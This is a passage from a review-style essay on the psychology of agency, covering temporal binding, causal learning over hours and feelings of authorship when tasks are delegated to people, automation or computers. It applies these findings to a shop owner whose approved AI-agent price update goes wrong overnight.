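Binding and ratings also responded differently to delay. Binding grew with the delay, but ratings averaged 5.9 in this task, compared with 7.0 in a task where the tone always came after 50 ms. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed in other ways and participants rated whole blocks rather than single delays.

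Dewey and Knoblich also describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and a second person was passively moved along with them. Both people showed binding, but only the one who started the movement reported a sense of agency.

Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, compared 39 hospital patients with depression and 42 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Participants estimated intervals of 250, 450 and 650 ms and completed the Sense of Agency Scale, a questionnaire about how much control they generally feel over their actions. The patients scored lower on the questionnaire (an average of 67 points, compared with 79) and showed less binding when the outcome was a tone. But across individuals, binding accounted for only about 1% of the variance in questionnaire scores, no more than expected by chance,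 and the two measures were not linked within either group. This is a weaker test than Dewey and Knoblich's, because a person's general sense of control needn't match what they feel about one tone.

Good and bad results also affect binding and ratings differently. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites work in which pleasant outcomes raised people's ratings of agency but affected implicit measures much less consistently.

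### Perceived causation and the effect of volition

Researchers have found binding when people watched somebody else press a button, when an experimenter pushed the participant's finger down and when a machine pressed the button. In *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) propose that binding reflects a belief that one event caused another, rather than intention. They suggest that this belief makes the interval seem shorter because people assume that causes lie close in time to their effects.

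On this account, voluntary action can strengthen binding by strengthening the person's belief that the action caused the outcome. For example, someone who chooses when to press a key has less reason to suspect that something else triggered both the press and the tone. Binding could then be stronger for a person's own actions without a separate mechanism for agency.

Several findings suggest that volition has some effect on binding. Lorimer, McCormack and colleagues (2020), in *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, compared outcomes that participants caused, outcomes that an experimenter caused and pairs of unrelated events. From the age of six, participants perceived the unrelated events as furthest apart. The odds of a longer estimate were 1.26 times as high when the experimenter caused the outcome as when the participant did. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a clock experiment in which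 people showed stronger binding when they believed that they, rather than someone else, had produced a tone. In their meta-analysis, Zhao and colleagues also found stronger binding for more voluntary acts.

Pooling studies doesn't remove a flaw they share. If the less voluntary movements in many experiments were also less predictable, the pooled effect of volition includes the effect of predictability. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that where researchers did find an effect of intention, it was rather small. Volition therefore plausibly contributes modestly to binding, but much of the binding in a typical experiment probably has other sources.

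Tramacere (2021), in *A causal view of the sense of agency*, would keep intentional binding as a measure but define the sense of agency as the awareness of causing effects through one's actions. Under this definition, a measure of causal belief can also measure agency. She cites an experiment by Buehner and Humphreys in which participants did the same thing in two conditions. Binding was strong when they believed their response caused the next event, but not when they believed it merely came first.

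This definition is close to felt authorship, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. Binding also appears when a machine presses the button, so it can't distinguish "I caused this" from "something caused this". That distinction matters for the shop owner who approved the price update, who by morning may be quite sure that the agent's price change caused the bad orders and still wonder whether those orders were their own doing.

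Gutzeit and colleagues point out that the second Würzburg experiment is also hard for the causal account to explain. Participants felt much more responsible for one color change than for the other, yet binding was the same for both. A defender could answer that participants registered the real link between the press and the last flicker but couldn't report it. That would reconcile the result with the causal account, but it would also mean that binding can occur when people feel little authorship.

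### What a five-hour estimate would measure

The Libet clock could not measure binding between the shop owner's approval at 18:00 and the orders at 23:00. Its hand would turn about 7,000 times in those five hours, and a reported position doesn't show which turn it belongs to. The method therefore can't register an error above half a turn, or 1,280 ms. A guess about the time of an event that evening can easily be off by a quarter of an hour, which is nearly 15,000 times the 61 ms of binding in the first 2002 experiment.

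Interval estimation has no such upper limit, since anyone can answer "about five hours", but that answer would come from a different process. Gutzeit and colleagues describe the standard model of timing, in which an internal pacemaker emits pulses and an accumulator counts them. Binding would occur if the pacemaker slowed between causally linked events, or if attention moved away and some pulses went uncounted. Participants in the laboratory know they will have to judge the interval and attend to it as it passes. The owner had dinner and went to bed, had no reason to keep track of the time, and didn't notice the orders arrive.

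An owner asked the next morning how long the delay was would probably look up the times of the approval and the first order and subtract. The answer would be exactly five hours and would show no binding, however much authorship the owner felt. Without those records, the owner would have to estimate the delay from memory, perhaps recalling that the approval came just before dinner. The number of events in an interval can change how long it seems, although Gutzeit and colleagues note that studies disagree about when it makes an interval seem longer or shorter. A busy evening and a quiet one could therefore produce different estimates from people who felt the same authorship.

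An underestimate alone wouldn't be evidence of binding either. In both Würzburg experiments, the shortfall in reproduced intervals was roughly a quarter of a second larger at 700 ms than at 300 ms, largely regardless of whether participants felt responsible. Researchers would need a comparison group that had the same evening and the same orders but had not approved the plan. Even then, shorter estimates from the owners who had approved it might mean only that they remembered the two events as connected.

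The laboratory figures can't be used to predict what a study over hours would find. If binding stayed at 61 ms, it would be too small to detect over five hours. If it stayed at the same proportion of the interval, about 24%, five hours would seem 73 minutes shorter. If it kept shrinking along the linear trend from the 2002 clock experiment, it would disappear within the first second. Dewey and Knoblich report that earlier work had found binding at delays of up to 4 seconds, but five hours is 4,500 times as long.

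### From weak binding to weak authorship

The effect of delay on binding doesn't show that users feel little authorship over work an agent does hours after they approve it. Binding falls with delay on the Libet clock but often grows with it in interval tasks. Nobody has measured it over hours, and it isn't clear what such a measurement would mean. Even if binding did disappear, the Würzburg experiment and binding's weak correlations with ratings give little reason to infer that felt authorship had disappeared too.

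In Dewey and Knoblich's results, binding was stronger at 1,200 ms than at 200 ms. The same reasoning would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion, that people felt more authorship over later tones and, by extension, would feel even more over work that an agent finished overnight.

Delay could still weaken felt authorship, but the evidence has to come from people's own answers. Those answers are more practical than binding for long delays, because the question "did you cause this?" makes sense after five hours as well as after half a second. But demand effects can still bias them, and answers given the next morning would reflect only a judgment of agency.

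Ratings fall faster with delay in some tasks than in others. In the first Würzburg experiment, ratings of outcomes that followed a key press fell by about 6 points between 300 and 700 ms. That is about a third of the drop that Ruess and colleagues found over a similar range, and it was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. In the second experiment, ratings showed no reliable decline. In both, participants chose a white picture and saw it turn yellow, so the result matched their choice and had no other obvious cause. Such a clear match may make felt authorship less sensitive to delay, at least below one second.

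## What ties an act to its outcome when hours lie between them?

When an outcome follows an act by hours, the person has to remember the act and infer that it led to the outcome. People can do this fairly well with enough practice. In *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, Zhang and Rottman (2023) found that people learned a cause more slowly when its effect came hours later, but after 16 days they judged it about as well as people who saw the effect at once. But a person who approves an agent's plan often has only one run to judge, and other events in the meantime could also explain the result. The other evidence here on causes and intentions comes mostly from delays of 1 to 30 seconds, although studies of remembered time extend to events years apart.

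People infer the link between an act and its outcome, even when the delay is short. Aarts and colleagues (2005) point out, following the philosopher David Hume, that nobody can observe a causal connection between their own action and its effect. When a tone follows a key press by a quarter of a second, people make the inference too quickly to notice. After five hours, the inference depends on what the person remembers and on what else might have caused the result.

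### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

Wegner and Wheatley proposed in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people feel they willed an act when they interpret their own thought as its cause. They imagine someone in a park on a windless day who thinks a certain branch is about to move just before it does. If this happened again, the person would probably feel they were somehow moving it.

The feeling of having caused an event, such as the movement of a tree branch, depends on three conditions. The thought of the event has to come shortly before it (priority). The thought also has to match what happens (consistency), so the feeling would not arise if the person thought of the branch moving and a nearby chicken moved instead. And there must be no other apparent cause (exclusivity), such as a lumberjack pushing the branch.

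The theory is about how people connect a thought to an act, whereas the shop owner has to connect an approval to an outcome. The conditions still seem relevant, because Wegner and Wheatley based them on research into how people perceive causes in general. In Albert Michotte's experiments, for example, viewers who saw one moving object strike another had the impression that the first launched the second, but not if the second paused before moving.

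On priority, Wegner and Wheatley gave two estimates of how long before an act a thought can occur and still help make the act feel willed. One is about three seconds, roughly how long people see an ambiguous figure one way before it flips. The other is 30 seconds, about as long as people can hold something in short-term memory without rehearsing it. On either estimate, planning far ahead adds little to the feeling of will unless the plan comes back to mind as the person acts. In their example, a woman who thinks of dumping soup on her boss's head, forgets the idea, and does it days later probably wouldn't feel that she had willed it.

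They tested priority with 51 students. Each sat opposite a confederate of the experimenters who posed as another student. The two rested their fingertips on a board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects, stopping every 30 seconds or so. On four trials, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name through headphones 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it, and then rated how much they had intended to stop there.

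Students rated their intention to stop higher when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after. When the word came 1 or 5 seconds before, their ratings were about as high as the 56% they averaged for stops they had been free to make themselves.

The evidence is thin, however. The confederate couldn't always force the stop, so each interval had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four intervals. The students also had their hands on the board throughout, so they may have felt that they were contributing to a joint movement rather than that their thought had caused it.

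A long delay most directly weakens priority. The owner was probably thinking about something else when the agent changed the prices at 21:30. They remembered the plan only at 08:00, after the outcome, just as students heard the word after the cursor had stopped. Wegner and Wheatley accept that people sometimes claim they intended an act even though they understood what they had done only afterwards. They suggest that consistency and exclusivity can then make up for the missing priority. An owner whose agent did exactly what the plan said might therefore still regard the result as their own doing.

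Delay affects consistency only through memory, because it doesn't change what the owner approved or what happened. An owner who remembers the plan only vaguely might fail to recognize a price they did approve, or accept one they never saw. Whether the outcome is good matters too. Wegner and Wheatley note that people usually picture success when they start a task, so a success matches the earlier thought better than a failure does. On that reasoning, an owner would more readily feel authorship over a good night's sales than over orders at the wrong price, whatever the delay.

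Exclusivity weakens as the delay grows, because more possible causes can arise in five hours than in a quarter of a second. The agent is also a possible cause, but it would be one even if it acted immediately.

### Intentions formed before the act

People often decide to do something and do it later, and the delay doesn't always weaken their link to the act. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes levels of intention. Long-lasting, abstract intentions, often called distal intentions, guide proximal intentions, which concern the act at hand. Proximal intentions in turn guide the largely automatic control of movement. An owner who approves a plan at 18:00 expresses a distal intention but never forms the proximal intention to change a price, because the agent makes the change.

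Vinding, Jensen and Overgaard (2015), in *The time between intention and action affects the experience of action*, tested waits of a few seconds. Participants watched a Libet clock with a letter in the middle that changed every second. In one condition, they pressed a key as soon as they felt the intention to. In the other, they noted the letter showing when they formed the intention and pressed when it reappeared 1, 3 or 5 seconds later. Each press produced a tone after 250 ms. Fifteen people reported when they had pressed, and twelve others reported when they heard the tone.

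| Wait between intention and press | Shift of the press toward the tone | Shift of the tone toward the press |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 ms | 124 ms |
| 1 second | 3 ms | 157 ms |
| 3 seconds | 17 ms | 169 ms |
| 5 seconds | 29 ms | 165 ms |

The shift of the tone was reliably larger after a wait of 3 or 5 seconds than after no wait, but it didn't grow steadily with the length of the wait. The shift of the press showed no clear pattern. *Unravelling intention* (2013), an earlier paper by the same group, also found stronger binding after a wait and concluded that longer-standing intentions lead to a stronger sense of agency.

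That conclusion goes too far, because binding is a poor measure of agency. Part of the larger shift may also come from the method. When no tone followed, participants who had waited placed the press 35 to 45 ms earlier than those who hadn't. If they also placed the tone earlier, its shift would overstate the binding. Vinding and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from binding.

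The participants also had to keep the letter, and so their plan, in mind throughout the wait, and even the longest wait was well inside the 30-second limit that Wegner and Wheatley suggested. Vinding and colleagues are uncertain whether their results hold for longer delays. The experiment gives no sign that a short wait between deciding and acting weakens the link when people keep the intention in mind and perform the act themselves, but the owner does neither.

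### Learning a cause over 21 hours

Zhang and Rottman analyzed data from 200 people who did an experiment on their phones for 16 days. Participants imagined taking a medicine called Primadine for one condition and also sometimes having arthritis pain. They had heard that the medicine might improve or worsen the pain, and they had to find out which, if either, it did.

Each day had two parts. In the first, the phone showed whether the participant had taken the medicine that day. In the second, the participant predicted whether they would have pain and then saw whether they did. They had to recall the medicine information without a reminder. One group did both parts back to back. The other groups waited about 3, 9 or 21 hours between them, so the 21-hour group saw the medicine information in the afternoon and the outcome the next morning.

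For half of the participants, the medicine made pain more likely:

| | Days with pain | Days without pain | Share with pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine taken | 6 | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Medicine not taken | 2 | 6 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The contingency between medicine and pain was the difference between the two shares, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the other half of participants, the figures were reversed, so the medicine prevented pain and the contingency was −0.5. Using both versions let Zhang and Rottman separate learning from a general belief that medicines help or harm.

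All four groups learned the relationship. Zhang and Rottman tracked learning by calculating how much more often participants predicted pain on medicine days than on other days, reversing the sign for those whose medicine prevented pain. In days 2 to 8, this measure did not differ reliably between the groups. In days 9 to 16, it was lower at longer delays, and the results were about 14 times as likely if it fell steadily with delay as if it did not. Among neighboring groups, only the 3-hour and 9-hour groups differed reliably. But delay had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of the medicine halfway through, so only one of the three measures taken during those 16 days gave evidence of slower learning.

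On day 17, participants rated the medicine's effect, estimated the chance of pain with and without it, said whether they should keep taking it, and recalled how many days of each type they had seen. Delay had no reliable effect on the first three answers. The comparison of all four groups strongly favored no difference, by factors of about 17 to 33, but a test for a steady decline favored no effect by factors of only about 2 to 4. The recalled counts weakly suggested that long delays still did some harm.

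The result is good evidence that people can connect events hours apart, but it applies only partly to the shop owner. Participants had 16 trials with the same medicine, and the differences between groups were clearest in the last eight. An owner who uses an agent to update prices every evening might build up similar experience, but one who approves a single unusual task would not.

The participants also didn't choose the cause. They learned from the phone whether they had taken the medicine, and the final questions were about what the medicine did, not whether they felt responsible for the pain. Choosing to approve a plan might help the owner remember it, but the experiment can't show that.

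Zhang and Rottman also helped participants remember. Each part of the day came with a picture of a place or thing, and participants wrote a short story linking it to the medicine or the pain. They had to confirm what they had seen before they could continue, and text messages reminded them to take part. Zhang and Rottman don't think these steps inflated learning much, because real events such as pain are often more memorable than a picture on a phone. An approval may be less memorable than pain, however, because it may be just a single click at the end of a working day.

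Knowing that a cause generally works is also different from knowing that it produced a particular result. A participant with perfect recall would know that the medicine raised the chance of pain from 25% to 75%. At the lower rate, about two of the eight medicine days would have been painful anyway, so the medicine accounts for about four of the six painful days, but no one could tell from the data which four. The owner who reads about the wrong orders wants to know about that one night, and knowing how the agent usually performs answers only part of that question.

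### Forgotten causes and misplaced credit

Delay can hurt because people forget the cause. Suppose a participant misremembers, on a fraction m of days, whether they took the medicine. Some painful medicine days then count as painful days without medicine, and the reverse also happens. Because there were equal numbers of days with and without medicine, the contingency that the participant sees is on average:

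perceived contingency = 0.5 × (1 − 2m)

If people get one day in four wrong, they perceive a contingency of 0.25, half the true value, and zero if they are only guessing. Over more days, they can detect a weakened relationship, which would fit slower learning that eventually catches up.

Zhang and Rottman also tested memory for individual days. Participants saw two pairs of pictures and chose the pair whose pictures had come from the same trial. They were right 51% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accuracy didn't differ reliably between the delay groups. Memory for particular days was poor even with no delay. Participants may have learned by keeping a rough running count or strengthening an association a little each day, but someone judging a single agent run has no such count to rely on.

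Delay can also lead people to credit the wrong cause. In *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, Buehner and May (2009) tested the attribution-shift hypothesis, which holds that people allow a cause limited time to act and credit any later effect to something else. Under this hypothesis, a delay makes the effect seem less likely after the cause and more likely without it, so the two appear less closely related than they are.

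In one study, participants watched a tank drive across a training range and judged whether disks caused explosions when the tank rolled over them. The explosions came at once or after 2 or 5 seconds. The experimenters also mentioned that aircraft out of sight might drop bombs on the tank, although this never happened. When the explosions were delayed, participants generally attributed them less to the disks and more to unseen causes. The shift was smaller when they had first watched a period in which the background caused no explosions. Seeing more of the delayed explosions didn't help participants discover the link to the disks.

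That last finding seems to conflict with the 16-day experiment, where more experience apparently did help. One difference is that Zhang and Rottman's participants always knew which pain report belonged to which medicine day, whereas the people watching the tank saw a continuous stream of events and had to work out which explosion went with which disk. If they matched them wrongly, further examples could reinforce the mistake. An owner with several agents running overnight might face the same problem.

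### Expected and variable delays

A long delay does less harm if people expect it. Buehner and May report that in their earlier studies, gaps of up to four seconds no longer harmed learning once people knew that the effect might take time. Zhang and Rottman describe experiments by Buehner and McGregor in which people who expected a long delay gave the cause higher ratings when the effect came late than when it came early. If the owner knows that the agent takes hours, a result the next morning may fit the approval better than one that appears within a second. This is an extrapolation, because Buehner and McGregor used delays of seconds, though Zhang and Rottman chose a medicine partly because both short and long delays would seem plausible.

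Variable delays are harder to learn from than regular ones. Zhang and Rottman cite experiments by Greville and Buehner in which people rated a cause as weaker when its delay varied more, even though the average delay was the same. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, also found that people learned faster when the delay varied less. He argues that people learn better from short delays only because these vary less. A nine-hour delay, for example, can easily vary by an hour.

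An invented example shows why regularity helps. Suppose one agent's changes always take effect between 21:00 and 22:00, while another's are equally likely to take effect in any of ten hours, including that one. An unrelated change is equally likely at any hour of the day. The first agent's change is therefore 24 times as likely as an unrelated one to fall between 21:00 and 22:00, while the second agent's is only 2.4 times as likely. If the owner initially considers both explanations equally likely, the chance that the agent caused a change in that hour is 96% for the regular agent and 71% for the irregular one.

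In the 16-day experiment, participants knew exactly when they would learn about the pain, so the experiment tested long delays but not uncertain ones. Zhang and Rottman suggest variable delays over hours as a natural next study.

### Rival causes during the wait

The longer the wait, the more likely it is that something else could explain the result. In the shop, a supplier's data feed might change a price, or a colleague might edit one by hand. Suppose that unrelated changes that could explain the wrong price occur at an average rate of 0.1 an hour, or once every ten hours, independently of one another and at a steady rate. The chance that at least one occurs within t hours is:

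1 − e^(−0.1 × t)

| Period | Chance of at least one rival change |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.17% |
| 1 hour | 9.5% |
| 5 hours, approval to outcome | 39% |
| 14 hours, approval to notice | 75% |

The 39% is the chance that another possible cause exists, and the chance that it caused the wrong price is smaller. If the agent's run and each unrelated change had the same small chance of introducing a pricing error, the run would be the source of an error about two thirds of the time (1/1.5), because in five hours there is one run and, on average, half an unrelated change. With a one-minute delay, the run would be the source more than 99% of the time.

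The last row of the table matters if the owner learns of the orders at 08:00 but doesn't know when they came in. A change made at 03:00 can't have caused an order at 23:00 the night before, but the owner can't rule it out without knowing the times. Any change made in the nine hours between the outcome and the notice then looks like a possible cause.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate. The chance of a rival cause in five hours would be about 5% if a relevant change happened once in a hundred hours, and 92% if one happened every two hours. The figures also describe what a careful person would infer, but an owner who never thinks of the supplier's feed may blame the agent, or themselves, without any doubt.

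This calculation depends only on the rate of changes multiplied by the delay, so five hours in a quiet shop could be no more confusing than half an hour in a shop with ten times as many changes. Similarly, Gallistel and Gibbon, cited by Zhang and Rottman, proposed that a longer delay before a reward doesn't impair animals' learning if the time between rewards grows in proportion. Animals can also link food to an effect up to 24 hours later, probably because this ability protected their ancestors from poison. It may help that an animal looking only for a bad meal has few possible causes to consider.

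### Remembered time between a cause and its effect

People who believe that one event caused another tend to remember the two as closer together. In *Perceived Causality as a Cue to Temporal Distance* (2005), Faro and others asked people to judge the time between historical events. Participants judged causally related events, such as the launch of Sputnik and the first moon landing, to be closer together than unrelated ones, such as Sputnik's launch and the Woodstock festival. The landing and the festival took place less than a month apart in 1969, so the true intervals were almost the same.

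*The influence of perceived causation on judgments of time* (Faro, McGill and Hastie, 2013) reviews similar effects over periods from milliseconds to years. In one study, participants chewed gum and then received false feedback that their alertness had improved. Those who learned afterwards that the gum causes such improvements remembered a shorter time between chewing it and the improvement than those who learned that it doesn't. For historical events, an expert's statement that two events were related shortened the judged interval between them only when the relationship had been unclear.

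Faro and colleagues suggest that people usually think of causes as forces that fade, like the push of a rock thrown into water, and so assume that a cause must have come shortly before its effect. Participants who had first written about causes that build up slowly, such as smoking leading to lung disease, shortened their estimates of the time between historical events less. An owner who thinks of the agent's work as a process that takes all evening might also shorten their estimate of the wait less.

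Participants in the historical studies had not caused the events they judged, so here too a shorter perceived interval shows that people believe one event caused the other, not that they feel authorship.

The shortening can also affect later decisions. Participants who believed the gum worked planned to chew it closer to the start of the next task, and Faro and colleagues warn that such people may act too late for the cause to work. An owner who remembers last night's price update as quicker than it was could likewise approve the next one too late for the morning's customers.

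## How much of the loss comes from handing the task over rather than from waiting?

Some of the loss comes from handing the task over, because people's sense of agency can fall when someone or something else acts for them, even if the outcome follows within a second. Researchers don't know how this compares with the loss from hours of waiting, because the relevant experiments used delays from a tenth of a second to about two seconds, and only one varied both the delay and the amount of work handed over. In several of these experiments, people who had decided exactly what should happen still judged themselves responsible, even though they had not carried it out.

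### Giving orders to another person

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied pairs in which one person led and the other followed. The leader pressed a key at a moment of their choosing, and a tone sounded 100 to 600 ms later. When the follower heard it, they pressed a second key as quickly as possible. In a second experiment, which analysed data from 23 people, the follower's press also produced a tone after 100 to 600 ms. The leader caused this second tone only indirectly, through the follower's key press.

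On each trial, either the leader or the follower estimated one of the intervals in the chain. Pfister and colleagues treated shorter estimates from leaders than from followers as a sign of binding. Leaders gave shorter estimates for the interval between their own press and the first tone, and for the interval between that tone and the follower's press. Leaders and followers gave about the same estimates for the interval between the follower's press and the last tone. Pfister and colleagues concluded that leaders felt agency over the follower's action, but found no sign that they felt it over the tone the follower produced.

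This method can only compare the leader's estimates with the follower's. Their estimates would match whether both perceived the last interval as too short or neither did. In the first experiment, estimates were also well below the true interval in every condition except when followers judged their own reaction time. The leaders' apparent binding to the follower's press may therefore be partly due to how people judge their own reactions.

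Pfister and colleagues offered three possible reasons why leaders' own presses showed no link to the last tone. Leaders knew that the follower had caused the tone, it came late relative to their own press, and two other events came in between. All three conditions are also present when a person hands an evening's work to an AI agent, since the agent produces the outcome after a wait and intermediate steps.

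*Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) used outcomes that mattered more to the participants. Groups of three women took turns as commander, executor and "victim". The executor pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock, and a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms after either press. In one condition, the executor chose freely whether to give the shock and earned €0.05 for each one, while the commander only watched. In the other, the commander chose and gave a spoken order, and both earned €0.05 for each shock. In both conditions, the commander and executor then estimated the time between the key press and the tone. The analysis covered 35 women, who rated their responsibility at the end of the session.

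| Role | Average estimate of the interval | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Executor, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Executor, obeying an order | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving the order | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, only watching | 475 ms | no rating reported |

Commanders gave about the same interval estimates whether they ordered the act or only watched it. Judged by binding, giving the order added nothing to their sense of agency. However, their responsibility ratings were not reliably lower than those of people who chose and pressed the key themselves. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. That may be so, but binding is a poor measure of felt authorship, so the ratings could equally be the better guide.

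Commanders in this experiment spoke, while executors moved a finger, so the missing movement could explain the difference. In a second experiment, commanders instead pressed a key that displayed the order on the executor's screen, and they estimated the time from their own press to the tone. Their estimates were no shorter when the executor had to obey than when the executor could refuse. The interval included the executor's reaction time, and Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too long for binding to appear. They think this unlikely because other researchers had found binding at delays of up to 4 seconds.

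Caspar and colleagues could not compare commanders with executors in the second experiment, because the two judged different intervals. The experiment therefore shows that several ways of commanding gave similar estimates, but not that commanding weakens agency compared with acting. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* found no difference in interval estimates between people who gave orders and people who only passed them on, but it also had no comparison with people who acted directly.

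### Partial help from a machine

People can also hand over only part of a task. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) varied how much help a computer gave its users. According to the summary in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), a low level of help preserved the sense of agency but a high level reduced it, even when the help brought people closer to their goals.

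Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found a similar loss without adding any wait. In their study, 24 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm toward objects. The system blended the person's command with its own:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

When α is 0, the person steers alone, and when α is 1, the robot sets the direction. When α is 0.5 and the robot's path lies 40 degrees to the left of where the person is pushing, the arm moves about 20 degrees to the left. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, and its speed normally followed the joystick, so more autonomy didn't make people wait for the robot.

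Giving the robot arm more autonomy improved performance but lowered people's self-reported sense of agency. The loss may come from the mismatch between what people commanded and what the arm did, rather than from handing over the task. Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could compute the angle between the two, 20 degrees in the example, as it works and use it as a signal of lost agency.

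*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports a flight experiment that varied both the amount of computer help and the delay. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched a simulated aircraft follow its planned path. When another aircraft blocked the path, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. The computer took over these steps one at a time.

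| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | person | person | person |
| Second | computer | person | person |
| Third | computer | computer | person |
| Highest | computer | computer | computer |

A message saying whether the maneuver had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the heading took effect, and participants estimated that interval. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver. With every additional step the computer took over, estimates grew longer and ratings fell.

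The third level resembles approving an agent's plan, because the computer has already worked out what to do and the person only presses a button. People pressed the button at each of the three lower levels, and the same three delays followed. The differences between those levels must therefore come from what people did before the press, not from waiting.

Automation lengthened the time estimates at 1,500 and 2,250 ms but had no reliable effect at 750 ms. This suggests that handing over the task causes a greater loss when the wait is longer. Another possible explanation is that someone who has just chosen and set a heading has less attention left for judging time, and the resulting error would build up more over a longer interval. Each rating covered a whole block containing all three delays, so the ratings can't show whether delay made the loss of felt authorship worse.

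Berberian and colleagues also found that longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average within-person correlation of −0.84, and concluded that binding tracks felt authorship. But each correlation rests on only four points, one for each level of automation. The correlation would be just as strong if automation lengthened estimates by distracting people less and lowered ratings because people knew they had done less. It therefore doesn't overturn Dewey and Knoblich's finding that people with stronger binding did not reliably give higher ratings.

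### Giving instructions to a computer

Didion and colleagues replaced Pfister's follower with a computer. Their first online study analyzed data from 35 people. Each key press produced a beep after 200 to 700 ms. A synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right" 300 to 700 ms after the beep, and a square on the screen moved that way 200 to 700 ms later. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction by pressing an arrow key, and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

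Participants knew in advance which of the three intervals to estimate and chose an answer between 50 and 1,000 ms. Their adjusted estimates were too short for the interval between press and beep, about right for the one between beep and voice, and too long for the one between voice and movement. Whether the instruction was specific made no difference.

The chain was unlike most computer use because the computer responded to a beep and nothing depended on where the square went. For the second study, Didion and colleagues removed the beep and turned the square into a ghost-like game character that won or lost 10 points by moving left or right. They analyzed data from 47 people.

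| Interval | True length | Average adjusted error | p-value against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press to the computer's spoken command | 300–700 ms | −41.9 ms | .006 |
| Spoken command to the character's movement | 200–600 ms | +30.6 ms | .059 |

Didion and colleagues concluded that people had a feeling of agency over the computer's command but not over the movement that followed. After 18 trials, they also asked participants how much they felt they had caused the character to move. Participants mostly answered that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and that they had not when the computer had chosen it.

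The adjusted errors can't show whether binding occurred. Errors depended on the length of the interval, so the researchers fitted a line predicting error from length and analyzed the residuals, which average zero by construction. Suppose people underestimated the first interval by 100 ms and the second by 30 ms, and the intervals were equally long. The average error would be −65 ms, leaving residuals of −35 ms for the first interval and +35 ms for the second. The second would then appear to show no binding, even though people had underestimated both.

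The study is good evidence that people shortened the first interval more than the second, but not that they did not shorten the second at all. Didion and colleagues report that unadjusted errors in the first study followed a similar pattern. Neither study had a baseline in which people estimated the same intervals without pressing a key. The two intervals in the second study also involved different senses, since one ended with a voice and the other with a movement on the screen.

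The second interval ran from the computer's spoken command to the movement, so estimates of it measured how closely people linked those two events. Nobody estimated the full delay from their own key press to the movement, which lasted between 500 and 1,300 ms.

The computer in these studies was also a very simple agent that followed a script, spoke one word and had no plan to carry out. Online interval estimation adds uncertainty, since Silver and colleagues found that the method of estimation changed how interval judgments varied with delay. Didion and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to personal agents or other systems where more is at stake.

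### What a specific instruction preserves

The ratings in the second study suggest that deciding what should happen matters more to people's judgments than carrying it out. People gave low ratings in the general condition even when the random direction had won them points. But they had no control over the direction when they pressed the space bar, so their low ratings were largely accurate, and the condition didn't test the effect of giving a vague instruction.

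A fairer test would compare pressing the left arrow with saying "go for the points" and having the computer work out that this means moving left. Both would produce the same result with the same reliability, so any difference in ratings would come from how specific the instruction was, not from how much real control people had. Users of AI agents often give the vaguer kind of instruction, and Didion and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much authorship they would claim.

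In Caspar and colleagues' second experiment, commanders rated their responsibility at 90% when the executor had to carry out their choice, 64% when a random process decided which instruction appeared, and 42% when the executor was free to disobey. Commanders also earned nothing from shocks in the last condition, but the ratings still suggest that commanders claim less responsibility when the executor has more freedom. Users might likewise claim less responsibility for what an AI agent does when it can depart from the plan.

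People can even feel some control over movements they didn't make. In an experiment by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, which Didion and colleagues describe, participants wore a smock while an experimenter stood behind them with his or her arms through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over these arms, especially when they heard instructions describing each movement in advance. This fits Wegner and Wheatley's consistency condition, since the thought matched the movement.

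*What is new with Artificial Intelligence* cites an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most actions to choose from and weakest when they had only one. A user shown a single plan to approve is closer to the one-action case, although they can still refuse the plan.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, separates three levels at which people can experience agency: making a decision, moving the body and causing an effect. On this view, someone who gives an exact instruction still experiences the decision as their own, even though an AI agent does the rest. Kong's paper is a conceptual analysis with no new data. By its distinction, the shop owner would have decided each price if they had approved a list of prices, but the agent would have decided each price if the owner had approved a request to "bring prices in line with competitors".

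### Several steps without a second actor

Pfister and colleagues' third explanation was that other events came between the leader's press and the last tone. To test this separately from delegation, researchers need sequences in which the same person takes every step. Muth studied such sequences in a doctoral thesis, *Step by step*, and found that binding still occurred, through a shift in the perceived time of the outcome, not of the person's own acts. Agency ratings fell when the feedback was distorted, as they do after a single act.

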